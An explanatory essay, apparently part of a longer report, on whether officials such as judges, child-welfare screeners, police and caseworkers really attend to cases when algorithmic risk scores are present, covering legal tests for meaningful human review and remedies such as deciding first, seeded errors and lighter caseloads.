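For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss approached 86 judges about a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania courts were supposed to have been using since July 2020. She interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission.

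The tool gives a defendant between 0 and 18 points, based on facts such as age, gender and previous convictions. After years of public criticism, the commission decided not to show judges the points. Instead, the sentencing form has a small box showing "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a pre-sentence report on the person's background, which might show that the person is a good candidate for an alternative to prison.

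The commission had therefore designed a tool to make judges find out more about people. It also directed them to the cases that judges in Dell'Acqua's model would skip.

The judges almost entirely ignored the tool. Only two said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's own figures show no change in how often judges ordered reports. Judges already had settled habits, such as ordering a report after every trial or almost never ordering one. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, and in many counties this was because the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.

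Other judges didn't know where to find the tool's output. One refused to believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Another was attending an online training session for judges while talking to Pruss.

Pruss argues that the organisation of the courts explains this better than distrust of algorithms does. The commission had removed information that some judges might have wanted, the pandemic had disrupted training, and the reports varied between counties. Some judges who ignored this tool were enthusiastic about others. Her explanation is persuasive, but it makes the result less useful for predicting what judges will do elsewhere. Two words on a crowded form are much easier to overlook than a score of 6 out of 6 that a pretrial officer reads aloud.

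The fact that a judge ignores a risk tool doesn't show that the judge is paying attention to the defendant. Roughly half of the judges Pruss interviewed worried that risk tools disregard a defendant's humanity. A formerly incarcerated consultant who had helped her plan the interviews had the same worry about judges who use the tools. The judges said they cared about a defendant's work, drug use and personal history, but Pruss didn't measure how long they spent learning about these.

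Closer attention can also harm the defendant. A pre-sentence report may take 60 days or more, and some defendants wait for it in jail. One judge refused to keep a defendant there for another eight weeks just "because some computer program said so". When a defendant faces a short sentence, the wait is a good reason not to look further.

### Looking for what the score left out

Some child-protection workers use a score but still consider the family's situation themselves. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by the research group GroupLens, quotes one who discounted old history that counted against a family. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". GroupLens credits workers with reducing the racial disparities in the Allegheny tool's output, whether or not they intended to.

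For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and questioned child welfare workers on the job, a method called contextual inquiry. The researchers found that workers' reliance on the software's score depended partly on what they knew about the family that the software didn't, and on how they compared its abilities with their own. It also depended on pressure from the agency and on whether workers realised that the software was predicting something other than what they had to decide.

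When a tool predicts something other than what workers must decide, they have a reason to keep examining cases themselves. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the Allegheny score reflects the likelihood of bad outcomes in the months after a call. A screener may be more concerned about whether a child is safe tonight. In Dell'Acqua's model, people examine fewer cases as the tool improves because it predicts the same thing they are trying to judge. A screener who knows that the score predicts something else has good reason to keep listening to the caller, even if the score is very accurate.

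She would also be using the tool as the county intended. The county meant it for calls that gave the screener too little information to judge the risk, so she could reasonably give it less weight when the caller had told her a lot. Her approach supports the view that tools redirect attention, because she concentrates on what the software can't take into account. This shift may depend on the worker knowing what the software has already counted, which Judge Brown could check only when he had time.

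### How far to believe officials about themselves

Officials who are asked about a tool have reasons to exaggerate their independence. Seven of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed said their sentencing was better than other judges'. Nine said that judges don't like being told what to do, but didn't think this was true of themselves. Among the judges DeMichele and colleagues interviewed, the strongest supporters of the PSA recommended it for less experienced judges and said that in their own cases it tended to confirm what they had already decided.

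They may have been sincere and mostly right. The Dane County judge usually agreed with the PSA even without seeing its recommendations, and a judge like this would find that the tool tended to confirm her opinion. But she couldn't tell which few decisions it had changed, particularly if she saw the recommendation before forming an opinion.

Automation bias is especially hard to detect by asking people about it. For example, some participants in the space-capsule study looked at contradictory readings without taking them in, so they couldn't have reported ignoring them.

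Admissions that make an official look bad deserve more weight. Judge Brown had little to gain by saying that he skips files, and several of Pruss's judges were ashamed that they knew so little about the tool. Such admissions show that these things happen, but not how often.

Questionnaires can reach more judges than interviews can. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey by DeMichele's team in which 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79 percent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 percent often decided as the tool recommended without often agreeing with its scores. Some of them may have deferred to the tool against their own judgment, while others may have doubted the score but thought the recommended conditions were sensible.

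Decision-makers may also describe a tool differently to different audiences. A judge who opens a hearing by announcing that a risk assessment guides her decisions may tell a sociologist that it is only one tool among many. The public has reason to want consistency and the sociologist is asking about discretion, so the judge may be exaggerating the tool's influence to the public and her own discretion to the sociologist.

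### Thirty-one women in Spain

The people being judged also see how officials behave. For its audit of VioGén, the Spanish police's risk-grading system, Eticas arranged phone interviews with 31 women who had gone through the system between 2019 and 2021. It found them through its audit partner, the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of more than 27,000 survivors. Seven lawyers also completed an online questionnaire.

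Forty-eight percent of the women described their experience with the system as negative, 32 percent as mixed and 19 percent as positive. More than 80 percent reported problems with the questionnaire, and 35 percent said that nobody had told them their grade. Eticas warns that the sample isn't representative. Women who join a survivors' network may have had worse experiences than others, or be more willing to talk about them.

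Some of the worst treatment happened before the software had any role. One woman said an officer called her a liar, so she stayed at the station from four in the afternoon until four in the morning to report to someone on the next shift, who treated her very well. Police in one city told another woman, a migrant, to go back to her country. She travelled to a second city, where officers took her report and the system graded her risk as high. Both cities used the same software, so it can't explain why the officers treated her so differently.

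Other complaints do concern the form. Women found some questions ambiguous, and a lawyer said there was no room for explanations. Police often asked the questions soon after an attack. One woman had an anxiety attack during the questioning and went to hospital, and another remembered "a cloudy moment with absurd questions". An officer could listen carefully to a woman in that state and still record the wrong answer. Some women didn't understand what the questions were for. One thought the resulting score was the distance in metres for a restraining order, so she was unlikely to notice a score that was too low.

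A low risk grade can make a woman who has gone to the police feel ignored. One lawyer said that clients feel deceived when they "see how they are not believed". The grade is a forecast of what the man will do, so it may be low even if the officer believed everything she said. But she went to the police because she was afraid, and a low grade can seem to mean that she has no reason to be.

Eticas had no comparison group of women whose police force didn't use VioGén. Researchers could look for one in Catalonia or the Basque Country, where the police don't use the system, although those forces differ in other ways too.

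Even a large and representative survey would measure how women felt about their treatment, which is only loosely related to how much the officer took in. Officers can record every detail while staring at the screen, or be kind and still tick the wrong box. One satisfied woman said the police "took care of me and calmed me down", but that doesn't show whether they got her account right. Her feelings still matter, since on Lord Reed's view of what hearings are for, a police force that leaves women feeling ignored has a problem even if its officers miss nothing.

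### Reading about a computer's decision

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three studies, some in a laboratory and some online, for *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They showed participants the same decisions about fictional people and asked how just each decision seemed. In every case a computer had decided against the person, for example by refusing a loan, passing them over for promotion or locking them out of a bank account. The researchers varied the explanation that came with the decision, such as a list of the factors that had counted for and against the person.

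Participants applied much the same standards of justice that people apply to human decisions. They worried that the decisions were arbitrary, that the computer was generalising from other people and that the process was undignified. One of Pruss's judges similarly complained that nobody could take all the human factors in a sentencing or bond decision and "put it into a number".

Binns and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected how just a decision seemed only when participants saw several types. When they saw just one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. A benefit claimant normally receives one letter with one explanation, so this result gives agencies little reason to expect that changing the type of explanation will make her feel more fairly treated.

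These participants were reading about someone else, and no human official took part in the decisions. The studies therefore can't show whether a claimant feels less heard by a caseworker who has a score on her screen. An agency could test this by having caseworkers interview every claimant in the same way, with a score available, and telling only half of the claimants about the score beforehand. If the caseworkers didn't know who had been told, they should listen equally closely to both groups. Any difference in how heard the claimants felt would then come from knowing about the score.

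## Ways of keeping reviewers attentive, and whether they work

When software scores a claimant's case in Europe, some of her legal rights depend on whether a person also looked at it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with several exceptions. Read literally, the article stops protecting her as soon as an official clicks "approve" on the software's output.

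### What the law asks of the reviewer

Regulators have tried to close this gap by asking what the official does. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data-protection law, took the view that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not apply it "routinely", according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since added a similar test to the UK's version of the GDPR, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026.

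The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify. Under draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should look at the decision while she can still change it, and have the authority to do so. She should understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. She should do this for every person, because spot checks leave some people with no human involvement. The ICO plans to use the final version as a basis for a statutory code.

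This is close to a legal duty of attention, but it has a gap. If the tool didn't use the claimant's letter, a caseworker could check everything that went into the score without opening the letter. The ICO says its criteria aren't exhaustive, so it could still object to such a review.

When the ICO examined recruitment tools, most employers believed that their managers were making the decisions. However, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers facing many applications were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. Because the test applies to each person, the ICO considers that a manager who studies the "green" candidates but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them has made solely automated decisions about the red ones. Skipping cases with extreme scores is a sensible way for the judge in Dell'Acqua's model to save effort,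 but it would fail the ICO's test for the people she skips.

This protection doesn't extend to decisions by the intelligence services. For them, the 2025 Act requires only that the process include "an opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision, so the test would be met even if the officer never used that opportunity.

British law used to prohibit most solely automated decisions with significant effects. The Act now allows many of them, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The agency must tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide a human review if they ask.

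Having a reviewer sign decisions unread can be worse than openly automating them. Suppose, as in the opening example, that a tool gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. Under open automation, if one in five of the people wrongly judged asks for a human review, and the review always corrects the mistake, 10 mistakes are corrected. A reviewer who reads half the files beforehand corrects 25. One who signs everything unread corrects none, and her agency may not offer people the safeguards for automated decisions, such as human review on request, because it believes a human made the decision.

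Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for systems used in migration and access to essential services.

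Regulators will find it hard to tell whether anyone is complying. Acceptance rates are a poor guide to attention, as the example of 1,000 cases showed, though some guidance has treated frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its outputs. Asking organisations doesn't settle the question either. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67 percent reported significant checking, but the employers with the recruitment tools would probably have said the same.

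### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the mock-defendant experiments with Chen, thinks the problem is more fundamental than vague wording. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 laws and policy documents that call for such oversight. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions. Others rely on officials' discretion to overrule the tool, or require their oversight to be "meaningful".

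Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what any of these policies require. They often defer to tools, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. When they override a tool, they usually make the decision worse. Explanations of the output can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong, which is a problem for rules that require reviewers to understand the system.

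Reviewing a tool's predictions may also be an unreasonable task in itself. Agencies adopt a tool because they think it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green thinks judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

If he is right, requiring human review doesn't help and also does harm, because it makes a bad tool look safe. It also shifts blame from the people who built or chose the tool to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators should have noticed the mismatch, but they hadn't chosen the system.

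Green finds the same difficulty in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about COMPAS scores. The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to let them determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that never changes one is useless.

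He wants the agency to carry the burden of proof instead, by publishing a justification before it uses a tool. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is. Humans alone should make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the tool is untrustworthy. If a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the tool could do most of the work, and too much human involvement might make the results worse.

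Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with a tool would have to show that the combination works. He suggests testing it with laypeople first, because that is quick, then with practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring staff after the launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. He models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

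### In defence of human review

Some evidence is more favourable to human review than Green's summary. He acknowledges that child-protection screeners in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores. The Colorado child-protection trial, published later, suggests that teams made better choices when they had a score, though they didn't simply follow it. Some of the 62 bail judges also outperformed an algorithm.

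The screeners and the Colorado teams also had information the tool lacked, because they had heard the allegation. Green's point that a better predictor is hard to check applies best to people who have only the tool's information, like the laypeople in his experiments. It applies less to an official who has just listened to a caller. A policy could therefore require review only where the reviewer has her own source of information, such as an interview, and openly describe other decisions as automated.

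Some defenders would keep human review even if it didn't improve accuracy. Lord Reed said in the Osborn case that listening to people respects their dignity, and Green himself accepts that individual justice needs human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. But this defence only works if the human listens, because a reviewer who signs a file without reading it doesn't improve the decision or give the claimant a hearing.

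Advocates for benefit claimants reply that agencies have rarely given reviewers a fair chance. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, agree with Green that an agency should first ask whether a tool is appropriate at all. They want humans involved in individual decisions, with enough time, training and support to overturn the tool's output. They write that human oversight improves outcomes, citing Green's article, although he concludes nearly the opposite. They concede that research doesn't yet show which forms of oversight work in benefit offices or what training reviewers need, so their case for better conditions is reasonable but mostly a prediction.

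Green's alternative also has practical problems. The Dane County trial covered 1,891 people and could measure the printout's effect on errors only to within about seven percentage points. Because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to two points would take about 23,000 people. A small county couldn't produce that evidence on its own. Green might reply that such a county shouldn't use the tool, or that it could rely on evidence from elsewhere, but he also warns that the effects depend on local details.

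A tool could also pass his test while reducing attention. In the earlier example of Dell'Acqua's model, the judge with the most precise tool made very few errors but examined only 6 percent of cases. An agency that had to prove only that decisions improved could easily justify using that tool.

### What the remedies would take from the time saved

Green and his critics agree that better-designed review might help. Most of the proposals take time, and agencies often buy a tool to save time. Suppose a caseworker with an eight-hour day needs 20 minutes per file without a tool and 10 with one. The tool lets her close 48 files a day instead of 24. The table uses assumed figures for the time each proposal adds, chosen to show the scale.

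| Remedy | Assumed cost | Files a day | Evidence from officials with real cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48 | – |
| Decide every case before seeing the output | Full reading, plus a minute to compare | 23 | No, only mock cases |
| Do this for a random tenth of cases | The same, for one file in ten | 43 | No |
| Practise with a tool that fails | Half a day a year | 48 | No, only a simulator |
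| Seeded errors | One file in 50 | 47 | Only an accidental fault |
| Written reasons for every decision | 3 minutes per file | 37 | Some, but not for agreeing with a tool |
| Lower caseload | A quarter fewer files | 36 | Indirect |

The cheapest remedies aren't necessarily the best value, since a remedy that doesn't work is expensive at any price.

### Deciding first

If seeing a tool's answer discourages people from looking for their own, one solution is to make them answer first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), using mock criminal cases and a task modelled on RisCanvi, a tool that grades the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's grade before confirming or changing it, and reportedly disagree with it 3.2 percent of the time.

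In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three defendants. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements that either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. They also saw a verdict from a supposed AI system, which they could confirm or change to a high, medium or low probability of guilt. Half gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, and the rest gave it afterwards. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third.

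| When the AI was wrong | Decided first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment | 66% | 37% |
| Right when they confirmed or changed the AI's verdict | 43% | 34% |
| Accepted the AI's verdict | 14% | 20% |

The first row compares people who decided before seeing the wrong advice with people who had already seen it. It shows that bad advice does damage, not that deciding first protects against it. The second row is a better test of protection because both groups had seen the advice by then. The remaining gap of nine points could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26).

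People who decided first rarely adopted the AI's verdict. Of the 74, 32 ended on "medium" and 10 on the AI's answer. The wrong advice seems to have made them doubt what they had read more often than it persuaded them. An official who moves from "low" to "medium" in the same way could still impose undeserved conditions on someone.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine defendants and three wrong verdicts from the AI. This time, participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI's verdict was guilty, the average rating was 18 among people who hadn't yet seen the verdict and 28 among those who had. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI's verdict was innocent, the averages were 80 among those who hadn't seen it and 71 among those who had. But once both groups had seen the verdicts, 31 percent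 of those who had decided first were right about all three defendants the AI had misjudged, compared with 30 percent of the others.

Agudo and colleagues found no clear protection for the final decision in either experiment, even though they had deliberately made the evidence easy to assess. They tested laypeople online and don't report how long anyone spent reading. An official who will have to defend her first answer might hold on to it more firmly, whether it is right or wrong.

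They suggest instead that the human decide, the AI offer a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle disagreements. This would give the person judged more attention, but it would take more time than working without a tool. The Dane County judge disagreed with about 30 percent of the recommendations the judge hadn't seen. At that rate, a second official who spent 20 minutes on each disputed file would add an average of 6 minutes per file to the 21 in the table. The total would be 27 minutes, compared with 20 before the office had the tool.

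Even if deciding first doesn't change anyone's mind, it records what the official would have done alone, which nobody knows about the Spanish police. An agency could require it in a random tenth of cases to learn how often officials who accept the tool's rating had already reached the same one themselves. It would also have to check that officials read those files before answering, since a busy caseworker could guess or enter "medium" every time.

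### Interfaces that slow people down

Doctors and designers call such devices cognitive forcing because they interrupt a quick, automatic response. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried several versions with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with a similar one lower in carbohydrate. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

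These designs reduced, but didn't eliminate, people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office that chose its software by asking staff what they liked might reject the most effective version.

Later results on first judgments conflict with earlier ones. In Green and Chen's experiment on mock defendants, people who predicted both before and after seeing the score were more accurate than people in the other arrangements. In Agudo and colleagues' study, participants' final verdicts improved little or not at all. The tasks differ too much to say why the results conflict. In the experiments with meals and mock defendants, participants could take in all the evidence in a minute or two, but requiring a 30-second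 pause won't make a reviewer read a 50-page interview.

The child-protection teams in Colorado used a milder version with real cases, hearing the whole allegation before looking at the score. The trial didn't compare this order with the reverse, so the order may not explain the good results. But it adds almost no work where someone has to hear the allegation anyway.

### Practice with a tool that fails

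Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully after seeing it fail. The 24 participants worked in a process-control simulator where the aid diagnosed faults. During training, some saw it give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might make mistakes. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of it. The researchers concluded that the training reduced complacency without removing the risk.

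This result is encouraging for such a cheap remedy, but the experiment was short and had only 24 participants. Parasuraman and Manzey's account suggests that the effect would fade as the tool kept working. It might fade even faster in a benefit office, where caseworkers seldom learn that the tool has misled them. They may need reminders more than once a year.

The content of the training also affects what reviewers learn to check. In a simulator, a wrong diagnosis contradicts a gauge, so participants learn to look at the gauges. A caseworker who practises on wrong income figures would learn to check incomes. She would learn to read claimants' letters only if the letter changed the answer in some of the practice cases.

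### Errors inserted on purpose

Seeded errors could remind reviewers to stay attentive. In airport security, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether she spotted them. One reason to do this is that people miss rare things even when they are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

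Seeding should therefore help most when the tool rarely errs. If a tool errs in 1 file in 200, adding an error to 1 in 50 makes errors about five times as common. If it already errs in 1 file in 20, the same seeding makes errors only about 40% more common, and the agency would do better to fix the tool.

The caseworker in the table would meet 20 seeded errors in about 1,000 files, or a month's work. That is enough to distinguish someone who reads every file from someone who reads none. Pooling results from ten caseworkers would give the office's catch rate to within about seven percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if caseworkers differ a lot. Measuring the catch rate is much easier than proving that decisions have improved, and it could supply some of the evidence Green wants from agencies.

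A seeded error could harm a real claimant if the caseworker misses it. To prevent this, the agency could use invented people, whose files would have to look convincing, or have the software hold back the decision until someone corrects the error. Staff might also resent the test or start hunting for planted mistakes. An asylum office could make use of that habit by planting omissions. It could, for example, remove an explanation the applicant gave on page 31 of her account from the summary, so that staff could catch the error only by reading what she said.

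Allegheny's faulty scores are the closest thing to a trial of deliberately planting errors for officials who judge people. But the screeners didn't know about the errors, so the episode can't show whether planting them regularly keeps reviewers alert.

### Reasons for agreeing

Some offices make staff justify an override or get a supervisor's approval for it, but ask nothing of those who accept the output. Green lists such rules among the practices researchers should evaluate. They may prevent careless overrides, but they have a drawback as a way of keeping reviewers attentive, because they add to the other burdens of disagreeing and make accepting the output the easiest way to finish a file.

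Requiring reasons for both would remove that difference. Some laboratory evidence suggests that people check more when they have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors. Such accountability isn't quite the same as having to write reasons, and officials may feel accountable for other things, such as the number of files they close.

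In real court cases after the Illinois reform, judges gave reasons and took more time when prosecutors asked for detention. But several rules changed together, and the study didn't test whether having to explain agreement with a score made judges read more.

A shorter requirement might be easier to defend than the one the appeals court struck down in Harris County. The caseworker could write one sentence naming something the claimant said that isn't in the tool's output and saying whether it affected the decision. If this took her a minute, she could still close about 44 files a day. This requirement would be harder to satisfy with boilerplate than a requirement to state that she had considered everything. The agency would also have to stop the software from drafting the sentence, because otherwise it wouldn't show that the caseworker had read the letter.

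### Fewer files

None of these devices will be much help to a reviewer who has no time to use them, like Judge Brown on his busy days. Both his account and Dell'Acqua's model suggest that a lighter caseload would lead judges to look into more cases.

The closest test of whether lighter workloads keep officials attentive comes from Colorado's unemployment benefit trial, which was not designed to test this. Adjudicators with no backlog and no AI wrote better questions than the office had sent, but the lack of a backlog may not have been the reason. A clean test would give randomly chosen caseworkers a smaller quota, with the same tool and files as other caseworkers, and record which documents they all opened.

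An agency could still keep part of the saving. At a limit of 36 files a day, the caseworker in the table spends 13 minutes on each and closes 50% more than she did without the tool. The limit would have to stay in place through the next budget, though, and managers may raise it, as the Home Office did with its targets for asylum staff.
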